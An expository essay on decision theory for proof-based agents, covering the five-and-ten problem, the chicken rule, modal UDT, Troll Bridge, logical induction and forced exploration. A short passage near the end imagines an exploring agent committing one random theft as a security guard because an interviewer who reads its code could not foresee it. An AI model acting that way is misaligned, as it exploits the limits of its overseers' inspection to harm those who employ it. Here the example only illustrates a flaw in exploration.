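An agent can sometimes learn something just from finding out that it is unaware of a fact. In one of Halpern and Piermont's examples, an agent considers two states possible, one in which it is unaware of something and one in which it is aware of everything. If p is true in the first state, the agent knows that if it is unaware of anything, p is true. Let p be a5. The agent could be in this position if it believed that designers hide the code only from programs that would otherwise take the 5, and that hiding it does not always work. If it then learned that it was unaware of something, it would conclude that it was going to take the 5, and a10 → u0 would follow. A designer can avoid this by leaving the code out of every agent, whichever bill it would take, and making sure that the agents know this.

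## Comparing awareness with rules against self-prediction

An agent can stay uncertain about its own action without lacking any words, beliefs or information about its code, provided it would take any action it proved it would not take. The usual safeguards for proof-based agents work this way, and an awareness design has to do at least as well.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov worked out the chicken rule in 2011, and Slepnev published a proof that it works in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent has its own code, the code of the universe, and an oracle that determines whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement. It follows three steps:

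1. If the theory proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the action provably leads to.
3. Take the action with the highest of these payoffs.

If arithmetic proved "not a10", the agent would take the 10 in step 1, making the proved statement false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, it does not prove "not a10", and for the same reason it does not prove "not a5". It also does not prove a10 → u0, which is provable only if "not a10" is. The agent therefore finds only the sensible payoffs and takes the 10. In the swapped universe, it takes the 5 by the same reasoning.

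The argument works only if arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Consistency is not enough, since a consistent theory can still prove something false about the agent. Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "not a10" would make the theory inconsistent, and corrected this after a reader pointed out the mistake. The theory also cannot prove that it lacks spurious conditionals, because that would prove its own consistency.

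Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's program. The theory proves from the code that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000, and it proves no other payoffs, so the agent takes one box. AV, the agent without a description of its program, took both boxes unless someone told it that the prediction would match its choice. An agent with the chicken rule doesn't need to be told this, and the rule passes all five of our tests on the problems considered so far.

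The rule applies even when the theory's prediction is not directly about the agent's action. Suppose the agent always pictures the bill it is about to take, and the theory proves that it will picture only the 5. The theory also proves that an agent that takes the 10 pictures the 10, so "not a10" follows in one step, and the oracle detects any proof, however indirect. A ban on particular formulas is weaker, because the agent could get around it by using others. An agent with a time limit is also less secure, since it might find the proof about pictures and run out of time before finding the one about its action.

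The rule has drawbacks. No ordinary program can do what the oracle does. An earlier version has no oracle but uses a length limit, which Slepnev calls a "magic constant" that nothing in the universe's code determines. Benson-Tilsen adds that it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule or delete it.

### Trying the best payoff first

Slepnev later found a way to do without a separate rule. The agent in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), now called modal UDT, in effect tries the payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that provably leads to that payoff. If it finds no proof, it takes a default action.

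Suppose the theory proves "not a5". Then it also proves a5 → u10, so the agent finds a proof while still trying for the best payoff. If the agent takes the 5, the theory has proved a falsehood. If it takes another action instead, that action came earlier in the order and also provably yields 10, so the agent gets 10. A comment under Slepnev's post states the general result that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

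The order of the actions determines whether this agent is uncertain about what it will do:

- If it asks about the 10 first, it asks whether a10 → u10 is provable. U's code supplies a proof, so the agent takes the 10. The theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves a10 and "not a5". Neither action is an open option, but this does no harm.
- If it asks about the 5 first, it asks whether a5 → u10 is provable. The payoff is 10 exactly when the agent takes the 10, so this amounts to asking whether "not a5" is provable. If the answer is yes, it takes the 5. Otherwise it goes on to the 10, finds a proof and takes that. So a5 is equivalent to □(not a5).

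In provability logic, any sentence with this last property is equivalent to "the theory is inconsistent". The agent therefore takes the 5 if and only if arithmetic is inconsistent. It takes the 10, but the theory cannot prove this without proving its own consistency, so the theory rules out neither action.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains why we can solve such equations in general. The formula for the agent mentions actions and payoffs only inside □, because the agent has to reason about the universe and cannot run it. A theorem of provability logic guarantees an equivalent formula that does not refer to itself. A program can work out whether that formula is true, so we can calculate what the agent does without the oracle.

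### Why the first guess matters

Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers agents that search in other orders. It assumes that the agent has finitely many actions, that the payoff depends only on the action taken, and that the theory proves the true payoff of each action. The agent stores the first payoff it proves for each action, then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. If two actions tie, it takes the one that comes later in its list.

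An agent's opening guess for an action is the first payoff it asks about for that action. The agent always stores either the opening guess or the true payoff. If it stored any other payoff, the theory would prove two different payoffs for the action, and therefore that the agent does not take it. Every payoff would then be provable, including the opening guess, so the agent would have stored the opening guess first.

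One action *dominates* another if its true payoff and its opening guess are both higher than the other's opening guess, with ties decided as above. Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one action dominates every better action and is not dominated by any worse one, and that the agent takes this action. With two bills, the agent takes the worse bill exactly when that bill dominates the better one. The table assumes that ties go to the 10.

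| Opening guess for the 5 | Opening guess for the 10 | Original universe | Swapped universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | takes the 5, gets 5 | takes the 5, gets 5 |
| 0 | 5 | takes the 10, gets 10 | takes the 10, gets 0 |
| infinity | infinity | takes the 10, gets 10 | takes the 5, gets 5 |

With guesses of 5 and 0, the 5 dominates the 10 in the original universe because its true payoff and its opening guess, both 5, exceed 0. Guesses of 0 and 5 appear to solve the problem until we swap the payoffs. Suppose that in the swapped universe the theory proves a10. It then also proves a5 → u0, so the agent stores 0 for the 5. Whatever it stores for the 10 is at least 0, so it takes the 10. By Löb's theorem, a10 is provable, and the agent gets nothing. (The tie is not essential, since the agent would make the same mistake if the 10 paid 1.)

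An opening guess of infinity works because no action can have an infinite payoff. The theory could prove that an action has one only by proving that the agent does not take that action. The agent would then store infinity and take an action with an infinite stored payoff, which would falsify a statement the theory had proved.

Benson-Tilsen's corollary concerns an agent that must choose its opening guesses knowing only the possible actions and payoffs. If some possible payoff is higher than the lowest opening guess, another action might have that payoff. That action would then dominate the one with the lowest guess, which the agent would never take, however high its actual payoff. So only opening guesses at or above the highest possible payoff guarantee the best result.

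This shows that playing chicken is necessary within a narrow class of agents. The result doesn't cover an agent that inspects the universe before it chooses its opening guesses, or one like AV, whose theory proves only one payoff for each action. It also doesn't cover universes where the payoff depends on anything besides the action.

### A penalty for being predictable

Modal UDT does worse when the payoff depends on what the theory can prove. Suppose taking the 5 always pays 5. Taking the 10 pays 10 unless arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the 10, in which case it pays nothing:

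- u5 ↔ a5
- u10 ↔ (a10 and not □(not a10))
- u0 ↔ (a10 and □(not a10))

A program that simply takes the 10 gets 10, since arithmetic does not prove the falsehood that would trigger the penalty. Modal UDT takes the 5. The theory can reason as follows:

1. If a10, then □(a10 → u10) or □(a10 → u5). The agent takes the 5 once it gets as far as asking about a5 → u5, so it can take the 10 only if it has already found one of these two proofs.
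2. If a10 and □(a10 → u0), then □(not a10). By line 1, the theory proves two different payoffs for the 10.
3. If a10 and □(a10 → u0), then u0. This is the penalty.
4. □(a10 → u0) → (a10 → u0). This rearranges line 3.
5. a10 → u0. This follows by Löb's theorem.

If the agent took the 10, then by line 1 the theory would prove another payoff for it. Together with line 5, this would prove "not a10", which would be false. So the agent takes the 5.

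The theory does not prove "not a10" here, although "not a10" is true, so the safeguard works as intended. But a10 → u0 is still provable. A conditional is provable when its second half is true in every model of arithmetic where its first half is, including nonstandard models with infinitely long "proofs". The safeguard ensures that the agent takes the 10 in some model, but the agent does so only in models with a "proof" that it won't, and the penalty applies in all of those.

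We could call the problem unfair because the payoff depends on more than the action. Some such problems are hopeless for a given agent. For example, for any program, we can design a universe that rewards only the opposite of what that program does. In this problem, however, the agent would have received 10 if it had taken the 10.

The agent also gets no warning, because the theory proves exactly one payoff for each action and so the agent's information looks complete. If the better action depended directly on whether arithmetic is consistent, the agent would find no proofs and fall back on its default, which would at least reveal that it did not know what to do. The argument depends on the agent and the penalty using the same theory, so it does not apply to an agent that searches a stronger theory, though we could redesign the penalty to match.

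### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a similar problem as a story. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, this means that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

| Action | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
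| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Let c stand for "the agent crosses". Staying pays 0, so we can simplify the agent to a program that crosses if it finds a proof that crossing pays 10, and otherwise stays. The theory reasons:

1. c → □(c → the payoff is 10). The agent crosses only if it has such a proof.
2. □(c → the payoff is 10) → □c. If there is a proof, the theory can confirm this and work out that the agent crosses.
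3. If c and □(c → the payoff is −10), then the theory is inconsistent. By lines 1 and 2 it proves c, and so it proves that the payoff is both 10 and −10.
4. If c and □(c → the payoff is −10), then the payoff is −10. The troll blows up the bridge.
5. □(c → the payoff is −10) → (c → the payoff is −10). This rearranges line 4.
6. c → the payoff is −10. This follows by Löb's theorem.

The agent stays and gets 0. Demski does not object to this decision, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski objects to line 6, because the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead it is certain of disaster, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

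A reader replied that the reasoning looks sane when restated: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent. Demski answered with a comparison to chess, where we have to work out what a move leads to before we call it foolish. If we instead assume that only a fool would make the move and would then play badly, we may reject a good move only because we always reject it.

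*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which presents an earlier form of the problem, identifies line 1 as the faulty step. The successful search causes the agent to cross, but the argument goes backwards, from the crossing to the search. This inference is logically valid, but it is a poor way to imagine what would happen if the agent chose differently. In causal models, we imagine an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects, but nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts.

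The same example is a problem for the idea that sensible conditionals have short proofs. Suppose the agent looks only for proofs of length up to n. The length of the proof that crossing goes badly then grows only logarithmically with n. A proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and cross. This conditional can still be proved by simulating the agent and showing that it stays, but then it holds only vacuously.

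Troll Bridge also affects agents that weigh risks. Suppose an agent gives probability 0 to anything that logic refutes, and takes any action to which it gives probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays if the two are equal. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0. Suppose it is provable that crossing has a payoff of −10. The agent then values crossing below staying, so it would cross only if it gave crossing probability 0. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, and the payoff would be −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing has a payoff of −10.

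This is a clear mistake. The agent should accept a small risk of an explosion for a good chance of getting 10. It refuses even if we make the explosion a millionth as bad, because it no longer treats the explosion as a risk.

### Awareness designs on the two problems

The agent in the original five-and-ten problem acts on a conditional it should not have believed, whereas in the two new problems it lacks a proof that the better action is better. An awareness set can only remove beliefs, so it cannot supply the missing proof.

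We can check this by replacing □ in the agent's program with X, for explicit belief, or with D, which requires every line of a proof to belong to the awareness set. Everything the agent believes in either sense is still provable, and the theory can prove this too, so line 1 of both arguments still holds. Line 2 of the Troll Bridge argument also holds if the awareness set is decidable, because the theory can then confirm that the agent has found a permitted proof. The agent therefore takes the 5 in one problem and doesn't cross the bridge in the other.

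We can remove the strange beliefs, though. If we hide "if I cross, the payoff is −10", the agent no longer explicitly believes that crossing is disastrous. This partly answers Demski's complaint, which was about the belief, not the decision. The decision stays the same because the program never uses that conditional.

Leaving out the description of the agent's program does more, because it blocks line 1. The agent cannot reason backwards from crossing to a successful search without knowing that it searches. Let i be a basic sentence for "the theory is inconsistent", and give the agent a theory T with these axioms about the payoffs:

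- (c and i) → the payoff is −10
- (c and not i) → the payoff is 10
- not c → the payoff is 0

T proves neither payoff for crossing, because it proves neither i nor "not i". The agent still stays, but only because it does not know the payoff for crossing. If we add "not i" as a premise, T proves that the payoff is 10, and the agent crosses safely.

An agent that knows its own code can also prove that crossing yields 10 if we add the premise "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to its theory. But the troll could respond by checking the enlarged theory, and a consistent theory of this kind cannot contain a premise that expresses its own consistency. T can contain such a premise, "not i", because i has no internal structure that T could use to construct a self-referential sentence. T with "not i" added has a model in which the agent crosses and gets 10, so this theory is consistent and "not i" is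 true of it.

The same is true of the penalty for being predictable. The agent needs the premise that arithmetic does not prove "not a10". With that premise, it takes the 10 and gets 10.

| Design | Step it blocks | Penalty problem | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden conclusions | none | takes the 5 | stays |
| Restricted steps, with a decidable awareness set | none that affects the choice | takes the 5 | stays |
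| No description of its own program | line 1 | takes the 5, or the 10 with an added premise | stays, or crosses with an added premise |

The extra premise has the same weakness as the premise about the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The designer has to establish from outside the agent that its reasoning is sound, and then tell it so. A troll might also decide that an agent who crosses because of an unproved premise is crossing for a dumb reason.

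### Defiance, omission and unfinished computation

Under the chicken rule, an agent cannot prove that it won't take an action, because it would respond to such a proof by taking that action. The agent is ignorant even though nothing is missing from its theory. This ignorance survives when the agent learns its own code, and it preserves the connection between the agent and its copies. Demski and Garrabrant point out a similar limit on predictors: if an agent does the opposite of whatever a predictor tells it, an accurate predictor cannot tell it the prediction.

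However, the possibilities that defiance leaves open are strange. As the calculation for modal UDT showed, the agent may take the 5 only in models where arithmetic is "inconsistent". This doesn't matter when the bills pay the same in those models as in reality, but the penalty problem and Troll Bridge are designed so that the payoffs differ.

An agent like AV doesn't know its own code because that information was left out, and the possibilities it considers are more ordinary. It imagines running a different program that takes the other bill, which leaves arithmetic unchanged. But someone has to choose that program and decide what else would change with it, and the agent could also discover its code.

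An agent can also be ignorant of something because it hasn't finished computing it, which requires no defiance and no designer choosing what to leave out. The most developed theory of this kind of ignorance is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to statements of arithmetic and revises them as computation continues.

We can picture each of these probabilities as the market price of a ticket that pays a dollar if a statement turns out to be true. Traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices, and the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of a theorem therefore approaches 1, often long before anyone finds a proof. The algorithm can also handle self-reference. For a sequence of sentences that each amount to "today's price for this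 sentence is below 0.5", the prices approach 0.5.

An agent could use such probabilities to calculate each action's expected payoff on the assumption that it takes that action, and then compare the results. As we have seen, this fails when an action has probability 0. When the probability is very small, the calculation gives an answer, but the answer may be bad.

Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it will take the 5. The remaining 0.1% consists of a 0.09% chance that a hardware fault makes it grab the 10 and lose it, and a 0.01% chance that it takes the 10 normally. Given that it takes the 10, its expected payoff is (0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.1 = 1. It therefore prefers the 5, which confirms its prediction.

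A market does little to correct this. A bet on the payoff from taking the 10 is called off if the agent takes the 5, so traders gain almost nothing by correcting the bet's price when the agent almost never takes the 10. A rule that makes the agent take any action to which it assigns probability 0 may not help much either. Benson-Tilsen notes that, in one framework for probabilities over logical theories, such a rule may only force the probability of such an action to be infinitesimal instead of 0.

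### Forced exploration

A stronger remedy makes the agent take each action occasionally, so that it learns each action's reward from experience. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of trying something else. It works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise the agent could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its normal choices. They suggest implementing exploration with a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do.

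*Troll Bridge* uses this connection to derive exploration from the chicken rule in small steps. The original rule makes the agent take any action it can prove it won't take. We can change this to any action whose probability is 0, then to any action whose probability is below epsilon, and finally have the agent take each action at random with probability epsilon. The chicken rule ensures that the agent can reason about each action, and exploration ensures that it also has experience of each.

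An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer could not foresee it, but an agent with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

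Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty if the agent and the predictor's copy explore independently. An agent that usually takes both boxes will occasionally, at random, take only the closed box. Its copy will almost certainly have taken both, so the closed box will be empty. The agent learns that taking one box pays nothing, although always doing so would pay 1,000,000. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev objects to a similar proposal because the copies would have to use correlated random choices, which is not very realistic in problems such as the prisoner's dilemma.

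Exploration does not solve Troll Bridge either, if the troll also counts exploration as a dumb reason to cross. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10 in a given round. The agent then crosses in that round only if it is exploring or its probability of crossing is 0, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. The premise of Löb's theorem holds again, so the agent crosses only when it explores.

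Demski claims, without giving the proof, that this also happens to an exploring agent that uses logical induction. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop crossing once it finds the Löbian argument. If this is right, unfinished computation only delays the mistake, and a long record of safe crossings does not prevent it.

An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning is less vulnerable. The troll can spoil its explorations, but if the agent starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses every time and gets 10, because it has no proof that could change that expectation.

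Demski concludes that Troll Bridge is not enough reason to drop the chicken rule, since spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind are much more common. One response is to accept that agents will fail on problems this contrived, and another is to look for a full account of logical counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers the problem "mostly settled" if some of the mathematics works out, but admits to having developed no detailed theory.
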